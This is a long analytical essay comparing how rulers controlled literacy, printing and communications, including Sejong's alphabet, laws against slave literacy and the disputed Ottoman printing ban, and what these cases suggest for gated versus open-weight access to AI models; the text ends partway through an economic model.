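# How rulers controlled writing, print, broadcasting and the internet, and what this implies for access to AI

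## Kinds of control and how to judge their effects

Information technologies, such as writing, the printing press, radio, the photocopier and the internet, let people record, copy and pass on what they know. A ruling elite is a group that holds decisive political, religious or economic power in a society, whether or not it holds office. Such elites have at some time restricted almost all of these technologies, whether to stop heresy or sedition, protect a guild's income, or keep a secret from a foreign enemy. Scholars still disagree about whether these restrictions protect a ruling elite or undermine it. A ban can stop an idea from spreading, but it can also draw attention to it and anger people who previously had no quarrel with the government.

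The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because a small number of companies and governments decide who may use the most capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power as one benefit of AI models that anyone can download. It also warns that releasing some models this way might enable serious misuse, and that keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power. Governments have begun to intervene too. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two models developed by the American company Anthropic, which led the company to switch both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

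### What a ruler can restrict

"Censorship" is too broad a word for comparing cases that run from the alphabet to AI. A ruler can restrict any of five things:

- the skill, as when several American slave states punished people who taught enslaved people to read;
- the machine, as when communist Romania made owners register their typewriters with the police;
- the act of copying, as when English printers needed a licence before they could print a book;
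- the channel, as when Soviet transmitters jammed foreign radio stations;
- the content, as when the Catholic Church issued a list of books that Catholics were not to read.

These kinds of control differ considerably in the burden they place on a government. A government that keeps part of its population illiterate has little need to censor what those people read, but it loses workers who could follow written instructions. Controlling content lets useful material circulate, but someone has to examine everything, so the work grows with the volume. Controlling machines takes little effort while they are few, heavy and expensive, but becomes much harder once they are small enough to fit on a desk.

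### Weights, APIs and gated access

The things to restrict are less familiar with AI. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run and alter the model.

A company can instead keep the weights on its own computers and let other people use the model remotely. Customers usually do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and get answers back. Gated access means that the provider decides who may use the model and for what, and can withdraw permission. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) gave the name "structured access" to controlled, arm's-length use of an AI system by people who do not possess it. Shevlane argues that this need not concentrate power in technology companies, because governments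 could regulate access decisions or outside bodies could make them. The design allows for this, but whether any government or outside body will take on the job is a political question.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) ranks the ways of releasing a model by how much access they give outsiders. At the most closed level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the next level, people can use it only through a particular application, as with the image generator Midjourney v7. Models with an API, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, are more open, and models whose weights are free to download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, are more open still. At the most open level, developers also publish the training data and code and put no limits on use.

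The step on this ladder that most affects control is the release of downloadable weights, because nobody can undo it. A hosting site can take the file down, which puts off casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. People who hold a copy can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests, far more easily than with a closed model. A provider that offers a model only through an API controls copying, the channel and, to a large extent, the content. Publishing the weights gives up most of that control and leaves control of the machine, meaning the expensive chips on which a large model runs.

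### Friction

Rulers seldom manage to suppress anything completely, and often they don't need to. They can instead add friction, which is expense, delay or effort that makes information harder, but not impossible, to reach. The political scientist Margaret Roberts has made the fullest case for its importance, mostly from evidence about China. Stanford University's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, a summary of one of her talks, compares friction to a tax on information that takes the form of small inconveniences.

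*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) opens with the case of Google. In early 2010 the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results and began sending mainland users to its unfiltered Hong Kong site. The Chinese government blocked that site and slowed Google's other services, so only about a quarter of requests to its email service got through. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013.

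Friction may not explain all of that fall. Google's Chinese rival Baidu may have been winning anyway, as Roberts acknowledges, and a large Chinese telecoms company dropped Google search from its platform in the same period. Roberts's interviews in China in the summer of 2010 are better evidence of friction's effect. Most of the young people who had used Google's email had moved to Chinese providers, and many of them had no idea that the government was behind the slowness. None of the students had downloaded a VPN (software that gets round blocks by routing traffic through a computer abroad) to keep using Google. They could easily have resisted, but it did not occur to them that there was anything to resist. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, Roberts likewise says that friction steers users elsewhere without making the censorship obvious.

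### Hiding how many people are discontented

A control can also work by keeping people from knowing what others read and think. Someone who already hates the government learns little from a pamphlet denouncing it, but may learn a lot from discovering that thousands of neighbours are reading the pamphlet too.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter provided the standard way to make this precise. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join an action before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Joining a riot, for instance, gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one participant, but people differ in how much safety they want before they join.

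Granovetter's example uses a hundred people, but ten are enough. Suppose ten people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 needs no company and starts to protest. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins. There are now two protesters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all ten are protesting.

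If the person whose threshold was 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the protest would start as before, but nobody would join. The other nine would see only one protester, and they all have thresholds of at least 2.

| Round | Protesters when thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, … 9 | Protesters when thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
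| 10 | 10 | 1 |

The table follows the rule n(t + 1) = F(n(t)), where n(t) is the number protesting after round t and F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. The protest stops growing when F(n) = n, which happens at ten people in the first crowd but at one in the second, where F(1) = 1. The average threshold is 4.5 in the first crowd and 4.6 in the second, and no opinion survey would reveal the difference between them. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does.

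A censor can get the second result without changing anybody's threshold, by keeping the person with threshold 1 from hearing about the lone protester. But if a clumsy measure annoys one person in the second crowd enough to lower their threshold from 2 back to 1, a protest of one becomes a protest of ten.

Such small changes probably matter less in real crowds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the model's outcome less sensitive to them. If somebody with a threshold of 2 occasionally joins after seeing one protester, for example, the chain can get past the gap. The model also takes people's preferences as given, as Granovetter openly states, whereas books and broadcasts also change what people want. It therefore describes only part of what a ruler gains by controlling books and broadcasts.

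The economist Timur Kuran added that people lie about their preferences. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification: people who dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. In Kuran's model each person compares two sums. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how far the person privately favours the opposition, and let S be the share of the public that the person expects to support it openly. With the letters slightly changed from Kuran's, the choice is between:

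- siding with the government, worth g(1 − S) + N(1 − x);
- siding with the opposition, worth h(S) + N(x).

The terms g and h are the social rewards of belonging to each camp, which grow with the camp's size. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. Nobody in the model expects to change the outcome alone, so that possibility doesn't affect their choice. Each person has a value of S at which the two sums are equal, and this is their threshold in Granovetter's sense. The threshold is lower for people who privately favour the opposition more.

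In this model, censorship keeps S low. It works even if people believe nothing in the official newspaper, as long as they think other people believe it or will keep pretending to.

The drawback for the government is that it cannot see S either. Kuran gives several examples. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin told a Swiss audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion, which came within weeks. Kuran chose these revolutions because they surprised people, and accepts that other political changes are slow and visible, so the examples cannot show that revolts are usually unforeseeable. But they do show that well-informed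 people have failed to tell whether a quiet country under censorship was contented or close to collapse.

### How a control can backfire

Friction works best when nobody notices it. People who notice a control may infer that the government is weak, since a confident one would presumably not bother to ban a newspaper, or that it is acting in bad faith, since a government caught hiding one thing is probably hiding others. Roberts argues that highly visible censorship damages the state's reputation for this reason. In a small example from the interviews, a minority of the Chinese users knew that the government was slowing Google down and kept using it despite the delays as an act of defiance. This is backlash in the strict sense, meaning resistance caused by a control rather than resistance that merely follows one and may have other causes.

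A control can also backfire without making anybody angry, by disrupting people who had no interest in politics. Someone who loses a favourite source of entertainment may learn to use a tool that gets round the block, and that tool also opens everything else the government has blocked. Stanford University's summary of Roberts's talk describes Chinese internet users who did this and soon went from looking at pictures of pop stars to exploring banned political material. People become willing to make the effort in a crisis, or when censorship is sudden and visible, which Roberts calls the "Achilles heel" of friction. A ruler who wants to avoid the problem should therefore move gradually and leave people an acceptable substitute, but rulers in a panic tend to do neither.

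### Why cause is hard to establish

Rulers tighten censorship when they already expect trouble, so if a government falls two years after doing so, the censorship did not necessarily provoke the revolt. In an invented example, ten governments expect unrest and all of them censor. Six would have fallen without censorship, but only four fall with it. Another ten governments expect no unrest and leave the press alone, and one of them falls. Someone comparing the two groups would find that the censors fell four times as often, and might conclude that censorship endangers rulers, even though it saved two of them.

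It is also possible to overestimate the effect of censorship. A rich state with an efficient police force may censor thoroughly but survive mainly because of its police.

The historical record also overrepresents censorship that failed. Banned books that went on to change the world are well known, but successful censorship mostly goes unnoticed because historians can't study books that no printer dared to take on. Kuran describes a related problem with revolutions. A revolution exposes conflicts that people had been hiding, and writers can then build a convincing story in which it was inevitable. The same hindsight makes failed attempts at censorship look foolish.

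Above all, no one can observe the same society without the control. The nearest substitutes are to compare a society before and after a control begins or ends on a known date, or to compare neighbouring places that lived under different rules. Both help, though other things usually change at the same time. In Granovetter's example, two nearly identical crowds produce one protester and ten. If countries can differ in the same way, even a perfectly matched pair would reveal little about how control affects revolt, and firm conclusions would require many cases.

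Four questions make the historical cases comparable. The first is whether the ruler restricted the skill, the machine, the copying, the channel or the content. The second is whether there was outside supply, meaning a source of the technology or the content beyond the ruler's reach, such as a press across the border. The third is how long the control held. A restriction that collapsed after a century may still have served every ruler who relied on it. The fourth is what followed, which may be upheaval (mass protest, revolt, religious schism or a change of regime), a slow loss of authority, which is easier to miss, or very little. Whether the control caused what followed has to be judged separately in each case, and the evidence may not settle it.

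## Writing: scribes, the Korean alphabet and laws against slave literacy

For most of history few people could read, even where nobody tried to stop them, because scripts were hard to learn, teachers were expensive, and most families needed their children's labour. A ruling elite can benefit from such illiteracy without having caused it. It declines when learning to read gets easier or cheaper, whereas a deliberate restriction on literacy lasts only as long as somebody enforces it.

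### Scribes in Egypt and Mesopotamia

The usual estimate of literacy in ancient Egypt is about 1%. The Egyptologists John Baines and Christopher Eyre proposed it in "Four notes on literacy" (1983), chiefly for the Old Kingdom, the period of the great pyramids. They had no census, so they used the decorated tombs of officials near the capital to estimate roughly how many men held high office at one time. They then added an allowance for the lesser scribes who must have worked under these men and compared the total with an estimate of the whole population.

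An error at any of these steps would change the estimate considerably, and other Egyptologists have suggested 5% or more. Reading was also more common in some places than a national average suggests. At Deir el-Medina, the village of the craftsmen who built the royal tombs, people wrote love poems, letters and records of legal disputes on papyrus, broken pottery and flakes of limestone. McDowell infers in *Daily Life in Ancient Egypt* that most of the village's men could read and write in some periods, because so many of these texts survive. The women also exchanged letters, though they may have dictated them.

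No known Egyptian law stopped a farmer's son from learning to write. Schools trained scribes for the palace, the temples and local offices, and they mostly took boys from elite families. A peasant household would have lost years of a son's work while he learned hundreds of signs, and he probably wouldn't have got a post afterwards. Scribes certainly valued their privileged position, and one text that their pupils copied out ridicules every other trade, but this isn't evidence that they kept others from becoming scribes.

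Mesopotamian cuneiform had several hundred signs, many with more than one reading. The Assyriologist Dominique Charpin argues in *Reading and Writing in Babylon* (2010) that some merchants, priests, generals and kings could read it, although modern scholars had long assumed that only professional scribes could. Niek Veldhuis explains in the essay "Levels of Literacy" (2011) that a Mesopotamian scholar needed the whole system, but somebody who only wanted to write a letter or a contract could get by with a small set of signs used for their sounds. Assyrian merchants trading in Anatolia early in the second millennium BC wrote this way, and many seem to have written their own letters. If Charpin and Veldhuis are right, people with a use for writing learned as much of it as they needed, which suggests that the effort of learning limited literacy more than a guarded monopoly did.

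The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss took a much darker view in "A Writing Lesson", a chapter of *Tristes Tropiques* (1955). It describes a chief of the Nambikwara, a people in Brazil who had no writing. The chief had watched Lévi-Strauss take notes, and during an exchange of gifts he produced a sheet of wavy lines and pretended to read from it who should get what. He understood that writing could give a person authority before he understood how it recorded anything. The extract *Levi-Strauss on the Functions of Writing* gives Lévi-Strauss's general conclusion that "the primary function of written communication is to facilitate slavery". He considered its use for learning and pleasure secondary, and thought this use could help disguise the exploitation.

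The main evidence that writing's chief purpose was domination is a correlation. Lévi-Strauss, quoted in LaFleur (2012), argues that the only thing writing has always accompanied is the creation of cities and empires that sort people into castes or classes. But cities also need to keep track of grain, debts and deliveries, so the correlation does not show that domination was the main purpose. The Incas even ruled millions of people without a script. Lévi-Strauss acknowledged this but replied that such empires did not last, which is a weak answer because many literate empires were also short-lived.

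In the same passage, Lévi-Strauss also connects compulsory schooling in Europe with military service and the growth of state authority, since a government can more easily hold citizens to its laws once they can all read them. A ruler may therefore want people to read, as long as they read what the ruler sends them.

How widespread literacy is does not seem to determine a society's political future. Baines (1983), in *Literacy and ancient Egyptian society*, concludes that writing cannot explain why radical change failed in Egypt or why it succeeded in Greece, because societies realise writing's potential in stages, over millennia.

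### The Korean alphabet

In fifteenth-century Korea, King Sejong made it much easier to learn to read and write, and some of the scholars who had already mastered Chinese characters objected. Educated Koreans wrote in classical Chinese, a foreign language. Clerks used *idu*, a system that borrowed Chinese characters to represent Korean particles and word endings, so they had to learn the characters too. In the winter of 1443–44 Sejong announced an alphabet of 28 letters designed for Korean. He published it in 1446 as "the correct sounds for the instruction of the people". In the preface he wrote that many uneducated people had things to say but could not put them in writing, and that he wanted everyone to learn the letters easily and use them every day.

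The alphabet's official name suggests that it was meant to help the state tell subjects how to behave, as well as to let them express their grievances. Volpe (2020), in *Writing and Reading Practices in Fifteenth-century Chosŏn Korea*, notes that other documents of the time used the name's word for "instruction" when a learned person explained a text aloud. Sejong probably expected officials to read moral and legal texts to people who would never read them for themselves.

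Early in 1444, Choe Malli and six colleagues at the Hall of Worthies, the royal research institute, petitioned against the new script. They warned that China, Korea's powerful senior ally, might hear of it and take offence. They also argued that Korea should not imitate the Mongols, Tibetans and Japanese, who had their own scripts and whom they considered barbarians.

The scholars' longest argument was about careers. Clerks who used *idu* learned some Chinese characters by doing so, and some went on to serious study. If the alphabet were enough for promotion, the scholars asked, why would anyone "go through agony and pain to study the principles of Neo-Confucianism"? (translation from Asia for Educators, *Excerpts from the Sejong Sillok*, 2022). They predicted that within decades hardly anyone would know the characters, and that officials who had never read the sages could not tell right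 from wrong. Many modern historians see self-interest in this argument, since the scholars' own learning was valuable partly because it was rare. But the scholars may also have sincerely believed that government depended on the classics.

The scholars had a better answer to Sejong's hope that the alphabet would make trials fairer. Clerks took down prisoners' statements in *idu*, and a prisoner who could not follow it might suffer for a single wrong character. With the alphabet, a clerk could read the statement back in plain Korean. The scholars replied that some prisoners could already read *idu* and saw the errors in their statements, but confessed anyway because they were being flogged. They concluded that fair punishment depended on the official in charge of the prison. Their argument is a sensible warning against expecting too much from literacy, but not a reason to withhold it.

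Sejong was unmoved, and asked why they approved of *idu*, an earlier invention for the people's convenience, but not of their own king's invention. Days after publishing the alphabet, he used it to write charges against several censors, the officials whose job was to criticise the government. When ministers protested, he showed them the document and told them to read it carefully. He also made the alphabet an examination subject for clerks. In the northern province of Hamgil, candidates had to pass that paper before sitting the others.

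The script was soon used in a way that might worry a ruler. In 1449 somebody used it to write an insult to the chief state councillor on a wall. Volpe reports that the culprit was probably a minor official, since a man of higher rank would have sent a formal memorial.

The only outright ban came two generations later, in 1504, when King Yeonsangun, a violent ruler who was then purging his officials, learned of anonymous writings in the alphabet that attacked him. He prohibited people from teaching, learning or using it and had books in it burned. Koya Culture's *King Yeonsangun Bans the Use of Hangeul*, which dates the crackdown to 1506, adds that he restricted access to the capital's gates, divided its people into those who used the script and those who did not, and threatened to punish anyone who failed to report a writer. This kind of search had become necessary because the alphabet was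 so easy to use that far more people could have written an anonymous attack. A scholar interviewed by The Korea Times (2023) says Yeonsangun had learned the script and used it himself.

The ban did not last. A coup removed Yeonsangun in 1506, but this is not good evidence of a backlash against the ban, because his killings of officials are enough to explain the coup. The alphabet kept spreading. *Eon'gan* (Hwang 2004) describes a tomb in Cheongju that contained 189 family letters written in it, mostly from the later sixteenth century. By the seventeenth century, people of the lower classes were writing such letters too. The studies that Volpe cites find wide use across the peninsula only from the mid-sixteenth or early seventeenth century. At most, Yeonsangun delayed the alphabet's spread by a few decades, and it might have spread slowly anyway, because no king had tried to teach it to the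 whole population.

The alphabet's low status probably limited its users more than the ban did. Hwang explains that documents written in it counted as unofficial. Men of rank wrote to each other in Chinese, and letters in the alphabet were nearly always written by or to a woman. Hwisang Cho's *The Power of the Brush* adds that the court mostly refused petitions in the alphabet. The highest civil service examinations tested candidates on the Confucian classics and on composing diplomatic letters in Chinese, so learning the 28 letters brought a farmer no closer to holding office, with or without a ban.

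The court also influenced which texts were available. It published moral primers, medical books and, in the fifteenth century, many Buddhist scriptures, but it never translated the standard farming manual. *The Power of the Brush* suggests that magistrates were meant to pass on the manual's advice orally, perhaps because few farmers could read or because the state preferred to choose what they learned. Translating the Confucian classics also let the government fix their official meaning.

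Ordinary people and women sent in petitions despite the rule, and commoners used a form of verse called *kasa* to complain about social discrimination and politics. Kings needed the alphabet too. During the Japanese invasion of the 1590s, King Sŏnjo used it for an edict urging his subjects to fight.

Classical Chinese remained the written language of government until 1894, when King Gojong ordered that laws should in principle appear in Korean script with a Chinese translation, or in a mixture of the two. By then foreign pressure and the example of modern nation-states were pushing the government to reform. The alphabet's low status had lasted about 450 years without preventing large peasant revolts, which broke out in 1811, 1862 and 1894. The religious movement behind the 1894 revolt had scriptures in the alphabet. It is impossible to tell whether letting ordinary readers enter government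 would have made revolts more frequent, or less frequent by giving those readers another way to be heard.

The effect of this neglect is a little clearer. One estimate puts literacy in southern Korea at about 22% in 1945, five centuries after Sejong's invention. It had reached 96% by 1958, after the new state made teaching people to read a priority. Japanese colonial rule, which restricted schooling in Korean, partly explains the low starting point, but the speed of the rise suggests that the script had never been the obstacle.

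### Laws against slave literacy in the American South

American slaveholders made teaching a crime, which no Egyptian ruler is known to have done. Their earliest well-known law dealt only with writing. In September 1739, enslaved people near the Stono River in South Carolina revolted and killed more than twenty white colonists. The colony's slave code, passed the following May, fined anyone who taught a slave to write or employed one as a scribe.

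Reading remained legal there, and from 1743 to 1764 an Anglican school in Charleston openly taught enslaved children to read the Bible. Lawmakers had a practical reason to treat writing differently. Slaves who left a plantation had to carry a written pass from their owner, and anyone who could write could forge one.

The later laws also covered reading, and they went further in other ways.

| Law | What it forbade | Punishment |
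|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 1740 | Teaching a slave to write, or employing one as a scribe | A fine of £100 in colonial currency |
| Georgia, 1829 | Teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write | White teachers: a fine of up to $500 and jail. Black teachers: a fine, a whipping or both |
| North Carolina, 1830 | Teaching a slave to read or write, or giving or selling a slave books or pamphlets | White teachers: a fine of $100 to $200, or prison. Free Black teachers: a fine, prison or 20 to 39 lashes. Enslaved teachers: 39 lashes |
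| Virginia, 1831 | Meetings to teach free Black people to read or write; teaching slaves for pay | Free Black people at the meetings: up to 20 lashes. White teachers of free Black people: a fine of up to $50 and up to two months in jail. Paid teachers of slaves: a fine of $10 to $100 |

These laws mostly punished the teacher, not the learner, and deliberately allowed some teaching. Virginia's law did not stop an owner from teaching a slave without payment. North Carolina's allowed slaves to be taught "the use of figures", because slaves who could count were useful to their owners. It banned teaching them to read and write because, according to its preamble, this tended to "excite dissatisfaction" in their minds and lead to rebellion.

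The lawmakers of 1829 to 1831 were reacting to David Walker's *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World*, published in September 1829. Walker was a free Black man from North Carolina who sold used clothes in Boston. He called slavery in America crueller than any in history, defended violent resistance and urged Black people to educate themselves, since their learning "makes tyrants quake". He sent copies south, many of them with sailors. These copies were outside supply in the report's sense, because no southern state had authority over a press in Boston.

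Copies turned up in Savannah that December. Georgia passed its ban on teaching the same month, imposed the death penalty for circulating writings meant to incite revolt, and required ships with free Black sailors aboard to quarantine. More copies appeared in Richmond in January 1830 and in Wilmington, North Carolina, that summer. North Carolina's legislature passed its ban in the session that began in November 1830, and Virginia's followed in April 1831.

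Nat Turner's revolt began on 21 August 1831, four months after the Virginia law. Turner, an enslaved preacher who could read, led a band that killed about 55 white people in Southampton County. Three of the four southern literacy laws in the table were a response to Walker or to the fear that his pamphlet aggravated, though popular accounts often present such laws as a response to Turner. After the revolt, Alabama banned the teaching of slaves in 1832, and South Carolina added reading to its old prohibition in 1834.

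#### How well the bans held

Nobody counted how many slaves could read, so the figures are estimates. W. E. B. Du Bois put the share at about 5% by 1860, and the historian Carter G. Woodson thought it was about 10%. In *When I Can Read My Title Clear* (1991), Janet Cornelius examined the interviews that government-employed writers conducted with former slaves in the 1930s, and found that about 5% of those interviewed mentioned learning to read while enslaved.

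That may be an undercount, since somebody aged 85 in 1937 had been only 13 when slavery ended, and not every interviewer asked. Newspaper advertisements for runaways sometimes mention that the fugitive could read or write, but they probably overstate how common literacy was, because literate slaves were probably more likely to run away. The 1870 census gives a rough ceiling of 20%. It classed about 80% of Black Americans aged 14 and over as illiterate, and the rest included people who had been free before the war or had learned since.

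Many slaves got around the laws. In her memoir, Susie King Taylor describes going to a secret school in Savannah in the 1850s, run by a free Black woman, with books wrapped in paper so that the police would not notice them. She later wrote passes for her grandmother. Heather Andrea Williams, in *Self-Taught* (2005), describes how slaves listened in on white children's lessons or met at night in pits dug in the woods. Cornelius shows that owners' wives and children also broke the rules by teaching slaves, often because they thought a Christian should be able to read the Bible.

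Courts seldom enforced the laws against such people. In 1853, in one of the few well-documented prosecutions, a jury in Norfolk, Virginia, convicted Margaret Douglass, a white woman, of teaching free Black children. The jury fined her one dollar, but the judge sent her to jail for a month. Slaves were usually in more danger from owners and patrols than from the courts. Former slaves recalled whippings, and some spoke of fingers being cut off, though there is little firm evidence of particular amputations.

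Violence and exhausting work would have kept literacy low even without a law against teaching slaves to read. Maryland, Kentucky and Tennessee never passed one, and most slaves there could not read either. The laws probably mattered most where they closed organised schools, because schools are easy to find and can teach dozens of people at once.

#### Whether the bans prevented revolt

No revolt on the scale of Turner's took place between 1831 and the Civil War, even in Maryland, Kentucky and Tennessee, which did not ban teaching enslaved people to read. Patrols, militias and the certainty of savage reprisals existed in all the slave states, and they explain the lack of revolts better than the literacy laws do. After Turner's revolt, white mobs and militiamen killed many Black people who had taken no part in it.

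South Carolina's ban on writing was also a poor safeguard. It had been in force for 82 years when, in 1822, Charleston's authorities hanged Denmark Vesey, a free Black carpenter who could read, and 34 other men for planning an uprising. Historians disagree about how far the plot had gone, but the city's rulers plainly did not feel the ban had protected them.

The bans were also poorly suited to stopping a pamphlet, because one slave in twenty could still read. Walker expected those who could read the *Appeal* to read it aloud to those who could not, so a plantation needed only one reader. Turner recruited by word of mouth. The laws may have made it harder for rebels on distant plantations to coordinate in writing, but no surviving evidence can show whether they did.

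Laws against slave literacy probably had more effect on escape. In 1836 Frederick Douglass, then a slave in Maryland, forged passes for himself and several companions who planned to flee by boat. Somebody betrayed them before they could leave, but without someone who could write, the group could not have made the passes.

#### Whether the bans turned reading into resistance

Williams argues that enslaved people treated learning to read as an act of resistance, and there is good testimony that prohibition made them more eager to learn. When Douglass was a boy in Baltimore, Hugh Auld's wife began teaching him the alphabet. Auld stopped the lessons, warning that reading would make the boy unfit to be a slave. Douglass wrote that this warning showed him how white people kept Black people enslaved and made him determined to read. He learned partly by giving bread to poor white boys in return for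 lessons.

By Douglass's own account, this was backlash in the strict sense. But the prohibition came from the head of the household where he had been sent to work, in a state that had no law against teaching slaves to read. Slaves in Georgia may have drawn the same lesson from a statute, but they could already learn it from the way their owners behaved. Cornelius also finds a strong religious motive. Many people wanted to read the Bible for themselves, and would have wanted to with or without a law against it.

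After the Civil War ended the bans, freed people sought the education they had been denied. Williams shows that they opened schools, hired teachers and put up buildings, in some places before northern missionaries arrived. By 1870 the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency for helping former slaves, reported more than 4,000 schools and nearly 250,000 pupils. Illiteracy among Black Americans aged 14 and over fell from about 80% in 1870 to about 45% in 1900 and 30% in 1910. The old bans accounted for less and less of the remaining illiteracy, because by then southern states were running segregated schools for Black children and giving them far less money than white schools.

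## Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Opponents of AI regulation often cite the Ottoman ban on printing as a warning. Unlike the American laws against teaching enslaved people to read, the ban does not survive in any known text. The Ottomans were a Muslim dynasty that ruled the Balkans, Anatolia and much of the Arab world from Istanbul, and they wrote Turkish in the Arabic script. Muslims in Istanbul did not print books in that script until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg developed movable type in Germany. Nobody disputes this delay, but a ban may not have caused it.

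### The missing decrees

The usual story is that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. An early source is André Thevet, a French priest who visited the empire in 1549 and dated the first decree to 1483. Sabev (2025) notes in *The Müteferrika Press* that nobody has found archival evidence to support Thevet's account.

The story entered modern scholarship anyway. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) recounts that one historian mentioned Bayezid's decree in a Turkish journal in 1911. Another objected in 1916 that the first could not have seen it, because the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553. Most later writers repeated the story despite this objection. But the gap in the archives weakens the case against the decree, since a genuine one would be missing too.

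*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) treats the ban on printing as a rumour and traces it from early modern Europe to the nineteenth-century Ottoman writers who adopted it, and then to the twentieth-century historians who made it standard. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz concludes that the surviving sources do not support a ban. European scholars thought the Ottomans inadequate, and came up with the idea of a ban while trying to explain why the Ottomans did not print.

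There is better evidence for a narrower rule that barred Jewish printers from using Arabic type. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who was in Istanbul in the late 1540s, reported such a rule in the city, and a Czech traveller later wrote the same. In 1634 Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector, was planning to print a book there in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin. He explained in a letter that the Arabic would have to appear in Hebrew letters, because nobody printed in Arabic type and "the Turks do not want it". Sabev, who collects these reports, cites the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that Thevet's claim arose from restrictions on non-Muslim printers.

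In his 1727 order permitting a press, the sultan promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. Coşgel and colleagues also infer from this wording that printing had been severely restricted. This is weak evidence, because court documents were full of such ornate language. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who first visited Istanbul in 1679, wrote that the Turks had no prohibition on printing and refrained from it out of concern for their copyists.

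A general ban on printing, punishable by death, is also hard to reconcile with the career of İbrahim Müteferrika, the court official who became the first Muslim printer in Istanbul. Without a licence, Müteferrika printed a map of the Sea of Marmara in 1719–20, dedicated it to the grand vizier (the sultan's chief minister), and started printing a dictionary in 1726. The only restriction seems to have been a rule, or a firm understanding, that Jews and Christians in the capital should not print in Arabic type, though perhaps everyone had just forgotten the decrees by then.

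### What the Ottomans allowed

Printing in other scripts began in 1493, when David and Samuel ben Nahmias, brothers from Spain's expelled Jewish community, set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. Sabev knows of no document giving any of these presses permission and thinks they probably did not need it.

The authorities did step in when one Christian group complained about another. In January 1628 the sultan's soldiers destroyed the Greek press after Jesuits backed by the French embassy misled the court into thinking the press was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic propaganda, but left other Armenian presses alone.

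Muslims could also buy Arabic books from abroad. In 1588 two European merchants complained that local people had seized their printed books in Arabic and Persian, and Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to prevent such seizures. Printed Qur'ans were more sensitive. Ottoman officials probably confiscated and destroyed an edition printed in Venice in 1537–38, which was full of mistakes.

Few people bought these imported books. The French scholar Antoine Galland, who was in Istanbul in the early 1670s, saw a bookseller struggling to sell a medical work by the Muslim philosopher Avicenna, printed in Rome in 1593, although handwritten copies cost far more. In the eighteenth century, a palace in Florence still held 810 unsold copies of the Avicenna, along with 1,967 of a commentary on Euclid and 1,129 of a geography, all in Arabic.

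### The licence of 1727

Müteferrika was a convert to Islam from Transylvania. He worked with Mehmed Said Efendi, who had visited France with his father's embassy of 1720–21, and with Yona Ashkenazi, a Jewish printer who knew how to cast type. In 1726 Müteferrika wrote a treatise listing ten benefits of printing, including cheaper books for students. He also warned that Christians would take over the Muslim book trade once their Arabic editions improved.

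The project met resistance. César de Saussure, who knew Müteferrika, wrote in 1732 that calligraphers had come close to rioting and had told the grand vizier that thousands of them would lose their living. No known document supports the popular story that they marched behind a coffin full of pens. In an undated order, Sultan Ahmed III responded to objections from two named men by declaring it inappropriate to reproduce verses of the Qur'an in books.

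The outcome was a compromise. The grand mufti, the empire's chief religious authority, issued a fatwa (a legal ruling) that permitted the printing of dictionaries and books on subjects such as logic, physics and astronomy. It excluded works on Islamic law, Qur'anic commentary, the sayings of the Prophet and theology (Başaran 2023, *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*). Sixteen senior religious figures wrote endorsements. In the summer of 1727 the sultan licensed the two partners and appointed three former judges and a dervish sheikh to check their texts.

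The state treasury lent the partners money for the dictionary, which came out in January 1729. According to İstanbul Tarihi's *Books Published in the First Turkish Press in Istanbul*, they printed 500 copies.

### Why a ruler might give up the revenue

Printing should have made the empire richer and so increased the sultan's tax revenue. Coşgel and colleagues built a model to explain why a self-interested ruler might restrict printing anyway. People pay taxes more willingly if they think the ruler has a right to them, and the sultan got much of his legitimacy from religious scholars. They gave the Friday sermon in his name, and a sixteenth-century chief jurist ruled that a tithe, literally a tenth, could lawfully be as much as half the crop.

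Let θ stand for how freely people may use the press. It is 1 if there is no printing and θ* if they may use it in whatever way produces the most wealth. The economy's output is S₀θ, so it grows as the restrictions loosen. The ruler collects a share β₀e^(γθ) of this output, where γ is the effect of printing on legitimacy. The ruler's revenue is therefore

R(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ).

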